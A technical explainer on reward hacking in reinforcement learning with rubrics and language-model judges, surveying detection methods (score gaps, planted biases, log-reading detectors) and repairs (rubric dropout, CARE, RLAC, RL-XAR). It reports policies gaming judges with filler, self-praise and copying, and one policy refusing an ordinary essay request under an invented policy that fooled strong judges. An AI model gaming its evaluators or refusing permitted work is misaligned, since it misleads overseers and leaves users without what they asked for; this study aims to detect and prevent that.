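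In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap kept closing to the end of training under GPT-OSS-120B, but under GPT-4o-mini it stopped closing or widened again midway through. Longer answers do not explain the difference, because answers grew most under GPT-4o-mini, where the gap stalled.

A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score gave a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. Both losses are small, so early stopping avoids a decline but doesn't recover the progress that a better judge would have allowed.

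The signal measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it will keep improving even if the rubric rewards the wrong behavior.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the final policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

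The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for what an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% was on criteria for avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more false claims.

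The instructions given to the judges that had no rubric may exaggerate the reversal. These judges had to count false claims, score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and rate conciseness before giving an overall rating. These instructions favour the untrained model's short answers. HealthBench favoured the trained policy, but about three-quarters of its weight also rewards things an answer should contain. Doctors could settle the matter by comparing the two sets of answers, but no such comparison was reported with the result. Even without one, the rise in false claims is reason enough not to trust the rubric score alone.

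The overall rating still fell less after training with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini.

A reward for factual accuracy can have the same weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a method whose main reward is the number of supported claims divided by one plus the total number of claims. An answer with two relevant, supported claims scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Adding seven true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. The policy learned to add such filler in both the original run and a repeat.

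Scoring answers without the training rubric can help show whether a policy is exploiting its judge. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges rated answers from 1 to 10 without the rubric, and the gains from training persisted. One judge came from a different model family than the training judge. Both could check correctness against a reference answer, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

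### Biases planted in a judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly what the judge's biases are or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by planting the biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge for the rubric and another to detect a chosen feature:

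training score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Each of the eight runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either instruction-following tasks or health questions, with one of four features: a set of specific words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format.

The researchers marked the start of exploitation as the step where the training score had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs.

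| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrase of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
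| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good output contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, measured over the first 60 steps. If 20% of good outputs contain self-praise, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If 30% of poor outputs contain it, the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.43, or 0.58. Within each set of tasks, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner.

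Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good work that accompanies it. But even the highest ratio is only 1.09, so early exploitation seems to depend little on this effect. The effect is clearer at the low end of the range, where self-praise occurred mainly in poor answers. The rubric score discouraged self-praise for hundreds of steps before the bonus had the stronger influence. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive, though it held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

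A policy may also fail to discover a rewarded feature because it rarely produces it. The two runs without exploitation rewarded blessings in instruction-following tasks and a fixed format in health answers, which Wang and colleagues think the policy seldom produced. If a feature occurs in one output in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts contain it, and GRPO can't reinforce a feature that is absent from every rollout. The policy might still discover the feature in a longer run or with larger groups.

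Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in five of the six runs. A developer who checks outputs only once every few hundred steps could therefore miss the whole transition. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When prompted for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

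The damage showed up on tests of the trained skill but not always on other tests. On an outside test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. A general benchmark may not reveal exploitation, particularly if its judge shares the bias.

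A developer can also look for weaknesses in the judge before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an audit that gives the judge short texts designed to win credit without answering the question, and records how often the judge accepts each kind. The audit uses the same judge prompts and settings as the training run, as any test of a judge should.

### Finding the start in the logs

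Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, outputs, total scores and step numbers, but not the bonus or the separate rubric score. The agent compares early outputs with late ones and proposes a feature that might explain the rising scores. It then counts that feature at different steps and narrows the range of steps until it finds where the increase began.

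Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the fixed format, which spread so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. On the other five runs, the estimate was within 16 steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was off by about 45 steps with either Sonnet or Opus. Simpler monitors that examined each step's outputs separately missed three of the six cases, and giving them the scores did not help.

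The comparison across time seems to matter most. A rise from 2% to 60% in the share of stories that end with a blessing looks suspicious, even though one such story looks harmless. A developer without an agent can do a basic version by manually comparing the highest-scoring outputs from an early step with those from the current one, then using code to count any phrase or format that has become more common.

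All six test runs contained exploitation, so they can't be used to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Each run also had one strong, artificial bias, while a real judge has many weaker ones. Some of these favor real improvements, as a preference for longer answers does when the early answers are too short.

### Tricks that also fool the reference judge

The methods so far rely on a stronger judge to detect when a policy exploits its training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail completely. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce these scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps and checked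 the results with GPT-OSS-120B.

The agreement figures below run from 0, for chance, to 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Did GPT-OSS-120B end up scoring the policy highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Yes |
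| 8 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Yes |

Policies trained with the judges that did not reason followed the familiar pattern, with their training scores approaching 9 while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either. A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary responses did not predict the decline, since the 4-billion-parameter judge in the table agreed less with GPT-OSS-120B than the 14-billion-parameter one did.

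Both scores rose with the judges that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. These curves alone would suggest that training had succeeded.

The researchers read the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy model. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused and cited a platform policy against writing text. It added a line marking the end of the response, then a note that the refusal was correct, then a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model used the same strategy in over 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, still failed to catch the strategy after the researchers rewrote its prompt several times to warn against it.

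The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, so a small model that refuses to write ranked above Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. A policy trained with a pairwise judge did about as well. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. The high scores were therefore not evidence of quality.

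Copying the reasoning may have made such a difference because a judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B also learns its weaknesses, so tricks that work on one also work on the other. That would explain why the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned reasoning from rewards alone gave a different result. It would not explain the success against GPT-4.1. That success suggests that strong judges share some weaknesses regardless of who trained them. The effect also varied by policy, as the Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's results on Arena-Hard.

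Reading a few outputs would have exposed the trick, and code could have counted the refusals. A sudden rise in the reference judge's score is as suspicious as a sudden fall. In Wahi's tests, the models that read stored answers scored 100% across six suites, while honest runs scored from 35.3% to 88.9%, so the cheating models would have stood out.

The way developers summarise a judge's verdicts can also hide damage. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares a base coding model with a version damaged by training on a judge's scores. When a model got credit for a problem if the judge approved any one of its 128 attempts, the two models' scores were almost the same. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad programs, a model that writes only bad programs has a 99.9% chance of at least one approval in 128 attempts. Developers can avoid this by measuring the share of individual outputs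 that pass and by running the code wherever possible.

### Copying text that the judge will trust

A judge can give a bad answer high marks for a quality that the answer really has. Systems that look up documents before answering often use judges that check whether the documents support each claim. An answer that copies a passage word for word will do very well on this check, even if it does not answer the question.

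In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained such systems with GRPO and GDPO. The reward was a set of quick-to-compute, word-based measures meant to approximate what judges look for, rather than a judge's score. The policies learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, they stated the right answer 21% of the time, down from 51% before training. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

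PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would get about a third right. Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, so a result of 21% suggests that many outputs contained none. Accuracy fell when the policy copied the passage instead of answering, but not when it answered first and then copied, which only gave the reader extra text. Some policies repeated the question instead of copying the passage, and this did not lower accuracy.

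The experiment shows that optimising for the outward signs of a well-supported answer can produce copying that a judge would reward. The copying recurred in three model families and with papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation doesn't explain it. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to copy if a judge supplied the reward directly.

Nagori found that missing scores were another sign. A widely used faithfulness judge returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers. Suppose 65 answers in 100 average 0.95 and the other 35 have no score. The overall average is 0.95 if the missing scores are left out and 0.62 if they are counted as zero. Neither figure is right, but the difference shows how much the average depends on the answers the judge skipped.

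When Nagori tried the obvious fix of penalizing bad formatting, the copying rate reached 0.99, compared with 0.27 with output cleanup alone. A developer who checked only the formatting would have thought the problem was solved.

A policy can also learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly. In the experiments in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a policy could either answer a factual question or say that it didn't know. At its default setting, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. A stricter judge rejects more wrong answers but can also reject right ones, which makes "I don't know" the safer response. The researchers therefore counted how often a trained policy said "I don't know" to questions it had answered correctly before training. An average score can hide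 this loss if the policy also gives fewer wrong answers.

### Signs, causes and tests

The same sign can have more than one cause, so a developer should confirm the likely cause before changing the scorer or stopping the run.

| Sign | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while a reference panel's score stalls or falls | The policy exploits the training judge's errors | Have the panel regrade newly credited criteria, and have people read the ones it rejects |
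| The training and panel scores both rise, but judges without the rubric prefer an earlier version | The rubric leaves out important faults | Count false claims, and have people compare old and new outputs blind |
| The reference judge's score jumps suddenly | A trick that fools both judges, or a real breakthrough | Read the highest-scoring outputs, then remove everything after the answer and score them again |
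| A phrase or format spreads across unrelated prompts | The judge rewards that feature | Add the feature to older outputs and see whether their scores rise |
| Outputs get longer without becoming more accurate | The judge credits filler or broad coverage | Cut the irrelevant sentences and score the outputs again |
| Answers repeat long passages from the source documents | The judge rewards support from the source more than an answer | Check the stated answers against a set with known answers |
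| More outputs receive no score | The outputs have a form that the judge can't process | Count the missing scores separately and read a sample of those outputs |
| The policy declines more often | The judge accepts refusals, or rejects too many correct answers | Ask questions that the policy answered correctly before training |
| Scores on a difficult test become perfect | The model has access to the answers | Add a case that no honest answer can pass |
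| The training and reference scores fall together | Training has broken down, and exploitation is unlikely | Check entropy and length, then restart from an earlier checkpoint with smaller updates |

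## Repairing the scorer as the model changes

A judge that passes every test before training can still become unreliable later because the policy keeps changing, companies update the models that serve as judges, or raters change their minds. The right repair depends on which of these has happened.

### Finding the cause of drift

Drift is a change over time in what a score means. It can occur when the policy begins to write outputs unlike any in the judge's tests. The judge itself may also change, either because the developer replaces it or because the company that hosts it updates the model without changing its name. Human raters can cause drift too, when new raters join or existing ones tire of reading similar stories.

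In each case, the judge and the raters may agree less often on new outputs, so a fall in agreement is not enough to identify the cause. The cause can be identified with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with trusted ratings that the judge and the raters both score again at intervals.

| Cause | Judge's new scores for the anchor set | Raters' new ratings of the anchor set | Agreement on new outputs |
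|---|---|---|---|
| The policy writes unfamiliar outputs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| The judge has changed | Changed | Unchanged | Can rise or fall |
| The raters or their standards have changed | Unchanged | Changed | Usually falls |

Suppose a judge gave 300 lighthouse stories an average score of 0.60 in January and gives the same stories 0.68 in April. Either the judge has changed or its average score varies that much from one run to the next. Scoring the set twice on one day would show which.

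If every story gained about 0.08, their ranking is unchanged. A constant shift doesn't affect GRPO, and the developer can subtract 0.08 when comparing April's scores with January's. If the ornate stories gained 0.20 and the others gained nothing, subtracting a constant won't correct the scores. A developer can mostly avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight judge or requesting a dated version from the provider.

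Raters should see the anchor outputs unlabeled and mixed with new ones, or they may try to repeat their old verdicts. The anchor set also has to stay out of the judge's training data and prompt. It becomes less useful as the policy changes, because outputs from an early policy show little about how the judge handles later ones. Adding some newly rated outputs at each audit helps keep the set current, while retaining the old ones allows comparison with earlier scores.

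The judge's agreement with human raters can also fall without any drift. As a policy improves, its drafts may become more alike in quality, which makes them harder for both people and the judge to rank. Having two raters rank some of the same new pairs helps to check for this. If the raters' agreement with each other has fallen as much as the judge's agreement with them, the pairs have probably become harder, and the judge may be as good as before.

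### The size of an audit

Small audits miss most of the changes that matter. Suppose a judge used to agree with raters on 75% of pairs, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 70%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the usual approximation is

comparisons in each sample = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Here the sum in brackets is 0.1875 + 0.21, or 0.3975, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each sample needs about 1,250 comparisons. At $3 per verdict, each sample costs about $3,750.

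Larger falls take far fewer comparisons to detect. A fall to 65% takes about 330 in each sample, and a fall to 60% takes about 150. With only 200 in each, the developer would miss a fall from 75% to 70% about four times in five, so a small audit that finds no fall is weak evidence that accuracy has held. Frequent audits raise the risk of false alarms. Ten audits, each with a 5% risk, give a 40% chance of at least one.

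Checking a new version of the judge takes fewer comparisons, because the old and new versions can score the same pairs. Suppose the old version was right and the new one is wrong on 7.5% of all pairs, and the reverse is true on 2.5%. Agreement again falls by five points, but about 310 pairs are enough to detect the drop. These pairs already have trusted ratings, so the check needs no new human work. It makes sense to run it whenever the judge changes and save the rating budget for the policy's new outputs.

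### Reward-model ensembles

After the overoptimisation curves of 2022, researchers first tried using several reward models at once. The policy receives the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest. If one model gives the ornate draft B 0.7 and three others give it 0.4, the average is 0.475 and the lowest is 0.4, so a trick that fools only one model adds little or nothing to the reward.

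Averaging several models' scores works poorly when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging four models reduces that to 0.05 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.079 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more such models would never bring it below about 0.071. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments found that reward models trained on the same data share systematic errors on unfamiliar outputs, which an ensemble alone cannot correct.

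Ensembles also take more compute, since the developer has to train every member and usually run them all on every rollout. If the developer averages the members' weights into a single model, only that model has to run, but every member still has to be trained. Judges from different companies might share fewer errors, though the refusals that fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 suggest that this protection is limited.

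### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for rubrics that takes much less work. The judge marks every criterion as usual, but code leaves a random 30% to 50% of them out of the score, always keeping at least three. The code drops the same criteria for every draft of a prompt, because otherwise a draft could win just because the criteria it failed were dropped. It makes a new selection each time the prompt comes up again.

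Suppose a policy has learned to open every medical answer with a bulleted summary, which the judge accepts as "well organised" whatever follows. If half the criteria are dropped at random, the summary adds nothing to the score about half the time. It still raises the score on average, because random dropping weakens every criterion in the same proportion. But scores become noisier, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

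Randomly leaving out criteria can fail when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar meanings and drops each group as a unit, so the formatting reward disappears half the time.

The researchers trained Qwen models of three sizes for 600 steps on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to an outside set of questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

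| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, scores fell 21.5 points from their peak to step 600 with ordinary training, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the best late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires a reference judge, while dropout needs no second judge or extra calls.

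The gains were less consistent in smaller models. Dropping half the criteria gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model no late gain in medicine, and the 4-billion-parameter model did better in science with 30% dropped than with 50%. In the medical runs, POW3R, which favours the criteria that currently separate the drafts, scored below ordinary training. This is consistent with the reasoning behind dropout, since POW3R concentrates the reward on fewer criteria. It also qualifies the good results POW3R's developers reported.

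All of this relies on Sonnet's verdicts. A constant bias in Sonnet could not explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, but a bias that grew as the answers changed could.

### Revising the rubric against a trusted response

Dropout leaves a bad criterion in place. CARE tries to find and rewrite it while training continues. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 first writes a response with the rubric in view. Two other frontier models check these responses, and only prompts whose response both accept enter the training set of about 9,000. Each training step then works as follows:

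1. The judge scores the policy's rollouts, and the program takes the one with the highest score.
2. The judge compares that rollout with the trusted response on every criterion the rollout satisfied. Criteria it failed can be ignored, because a policy can't exploit a criterion without satisfying it.
3. If the rollout satisfied a criterion by a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that forbids the trick.
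4. If there was no trick, the judge looks for the most important real difference between the two responses and turns it into a new or sharper criterion.
5. GRPO updates the policy with the revised rubric.

A response that breaks one of the added rules scores zero. Suppose a draft of the lighthouse story meets the criterion "An early detail prepares the ending" by telling the reader to remember the chair, while the trusted story just has the keeper sit in it. The judge could add a rule against announcing the detail, and a draft that had scored 0.9 would then score zero for breaking it.

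Li, Song and colleagues tested the method mainly on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4.1's on 300 separate prompts. CARE was the only method whose win rate kept improving over 300 steps, and it also did best on three outside tests of general requests and instruction following. Training the model to imitate GPT-4.1's responses directly was less reliable. It helped the untuned model on one test but did worse than ordinary rubric training when the starting model had already learned to follow instructions.

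Three hundred steps is a fairly short run. In the dropout experiment, the reference scores peaked around step 200 to 240, and the worst damage came later. Steps are not equivalent across experiments, but a longer run would better test a method meant to keep up with the policy.

CARE adds at least one judge call per prompt at each step. Each call contains two full responses, and the judge also has to score drafts against any revised criteria. A false alarm introduces a mistaken rule that gives good drafts a score of zero.

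The trusted response is the weakest part of the method for fiction. GPT-4.1's answer to a factual question can show what an honest answer looks like, but its lighthouse story may have the same faults as the policy's, and the comparison would then miss them. CARE allows a new criterion to reflect something the policy did better, so the trusted response doesn't set an upper limit on quality, but the judge still has to recognise the improvement.

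### Rubrics that evolve with the policy

Other methods find new criteria without a trusted response. Li, Song and colleagues write that RLER, the method behind the DR Tulu research model, compares all the rollouts for a prompt and turns their differences into criteria. Another approach compares responses from the current policy with those from a reference copy. Both can detect a habit that appeared only during training.

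The drawback is that two rollouts can differ without one being better. If one draft names the keeper and another doesn't, the judge may add a criterion about names. Li, Song and colleagues also object that these methods keep adding criteria without rewriting faulty ones, so the list grows and its items begin to conflict.

Changing the rubric also makes the training curve hard to read. A draft that meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.80. If the judge adds three criteria that the draft fails, its score drops to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. The score might therefore fall while the policy is improving, or rise while the policy is getting worse if the added criteria are easy. Scoring the anchor set with each new version of the rubric shows how much of the change in score came from the rubric.

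Some methods also train the rubric writer along with the policy. The writer might earn a reward whenever its rubric leads a judge to choose the response already known to be better. The easiest way to earn this reward can be to put the answer in the rubric. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", the criterion "The response gives 408" makes the judge's choice trivial. This is harmless when the answer is right, but a rubric writer that shares the policy's weights will tend to make the same mistakes. If both produce 398, the rubric rewards the error and training reinforces it.

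The same shortcut works for stories. If the rubric writer is told that readers preferred draft D, it can add the criterion "The keeper still listens to the dead radio", which identifies D without describing anything that makes it good. The program can guard against this by hiding the preferred response from the rubric writer, and by testing whether each rubric still favours good responses that take a different approach, such as a fine story in which the radio works again.

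Yang and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that policies and evaluators trained together may adapt to each other while results under independent criteria stop improving or get worse. The reference measure therefore has to stay out of both models' training.

### A critic whose claims can be checked

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic instead of a full rubric. The critic is a second model that reads each output from the policy and names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An outside check, such as a reference source or a program, then determines whether the critic is right. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

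An output is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test, so a critic only needs to find that test. A biography with 26 true statements and one false one would pass a check of one randomly chosen statement 96% of the time. A critic that has learned where the policy tends to go wrong will find the false statement much more often. As the policy stops making one kind of error, the critic has to find another, so the test changes with the policy.

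The researchers trained Qwen models to write short biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The biographies covered 120 people in training and 50 in testing. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | True facts | False facts | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Conventional reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
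| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and outside check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic cut the number of checks by more than four-fifths. Accuracy matched that of full checking and may have been higher, but a two-point difference on 50 biographies is not strong evidence, and the policy also stated slightly fewer true facts. In a second experiment, on writing code, the method had the highest average scores while using 9% of the training data. The reduction in checks does not account for the computation needed to train and run the critic.

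The method needs an outside check that neither the policy nor the critic can influence. Code can check the complaint "The story never mentions the radio", and a search can check "The plan cites a paper that does not exist". But "The ending is sentimental" needs a judge, which both the policy and the critic could learn to exploit. For open-ended work, the method therefore suits the factual parts of an output, while other scorers handle the rest.

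### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

In September 2026, Meta announced reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), a method aimed at improving writing quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to make research agents communicate better with people. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) reports the results from Meta's announcement.

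The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges read every pair in both orders and preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When GPT-5.6 wrote an ordinary rubric for each task, the model's section scored higher every time. Meta found that its early rubrics rewarded broad coverage and fluency, and penalised authors for things they had left out on purpose.

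RL-XAR starts from the assumption that the experts' text is better:

1. The researchers collect expert passages and have a model write alternatives.
2. They revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher.
3. They train the policy with the resulting rubrics.
4. They repeat the process with the improved policy's text as the alternative.

In a first trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts went from trailing by 4.2 on unseen papers to leading by 2.76 after seven rounds of revision. Meta then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for two rounds on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model supplied the training scores, and GPT-5.6 applied the rubrics for the reported results. On these scales, human writing scores 10.

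| Task | Before training | After training | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 for the next best |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 to 7.9 |

The trained model's paper sections scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three rubrics. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred them to the untrained model's 16 times to 2, and readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times to 1. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed that the team had "solved the AI slop problem".

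The human comparisons support a smaller claim, that the trained model is very likely better than the untrained one. If the verdicts are independent, 16 out of 18 implies a true preference rate between about 65% and 99%, and 19 out of 20 implies one between about 75% and nearly 100%. The comparisons don't show whether the trained model writes as well as experts or GPT-5.6, because raters compared it only with the untrained model. The people rating the paper sections were rating sections of their own papers, so they knew the material well, but they had also developed the method and might have recognised the style it rewards.

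The scores out of 10 are weaker evidence because they come from rubrics that Meta made to favour one kind of text and then trained the model to satisfy. Meta acknowledges that the rubrics may still be biased towards its model. The Wikipedia result shows that the training does not work everywhere, which Meta attributes partly to the limits of the Qwen judge.

The assumption that expert text is better also needs testing. It is plausible for a published introduction that was revised for weeks, but it failed for the law professors, who preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' quick ones. Where the assumption is false, revising a rubric until the human text scores higher will make it reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. A typical sign might be an abrupt omission, which is good in some papers and a mistake in others.

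Before the revision starts, independent experts could test this by comparing each original with its replacement without knowing which is which. The researchers would then keep only the pairs in which most experts prefer the original. A second test would run the rubric on pairs of human-written sections of known quality, such as an early draft and the final version. A rubric that only distinguishes human writing from model writing would do no better than chance on those pairs.

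### When to stop, retrain the judge or return to raters

A run should stop when the training score keeps rising but the reference score has fallen at two or three checks in a row. The developer can then go back to the checkpoint before the decline. A sudden rise in both scores is also a reason to pause until someone has read the outputs. Continuing with a milder repair, such as dropout, makes sense only if the reference score has levelled off but not yet fallen, because dropout slowed the decline in the experiments but didn't reverse it.

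The developer should retrain the judge when its scores for the anchor set are steady, its agreement with raters on new outputs has fallen, and the raters still agree with one another. The new training examples should come from the current policy. After retraining, the developer should score the anchor set again. If the new judge does worse on the old outputs, it may now detect the latest trick but miss earlier ones, which the policy could start using again.

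If the anchor scores show that an update changed the judge, returning to the old version is simpler than retraining. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the developer can use the new one to rescore saved outputs from earlier checkpoints, so that the scores for all checkpoints are on one scale. If the raters' standards have changed, the raters need to agree on the new criteria and regrade the anchor set before the developer retrains the judge. Otherwise, the judge will learn from a mixture of old and new standards.

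People are most needed when the judges can't settle the question, for example when strong judges disagree or all approve outputs that look wrong to a reader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) build this return to experts into the training schedule. They train against a substitute for expert judgment, stop when overoptimisation begins, collect new expert feedback on a small number of outputs, and update the substitute. The substitute is a language model that learns from examples in its prompt, and the experts give their feedback in words, so a few detailed comments can change it without retraining.

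It is probably worth the extra time to ask experts what exactly is wrong with an output, and not only which of two outputs they prefer. Li, Jin and colleagues had Meta's Muse Spark model build tests for research agents, including the grading criteria. Muse Spark scored 84.4 on a test about replies to peer reviewers that it had built from one sentence of human direction. It scored 43.5 on a version built with detailed instructions and sources selected by a person, so that version was much harder. Both versions had passed validity checks. The experiment supports asking for detailed comments only indirectly, because it concerned tests and not training rewards, and the choice of sources may explain part of the difference.

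Any repair also needs its own test, because it can make the problem worse. The formatting penalty did so in Nagori's experiments, which compared six matched sets of runs with and without it. A developer can make a smaller comparison by starting two short runs from one checkpoint, one with the repair and one without, and having raters compare the outputs blind. If the raters barely agree on those outputs, neither a new judge nor a new rubric will help, and it is better to end training on that task.
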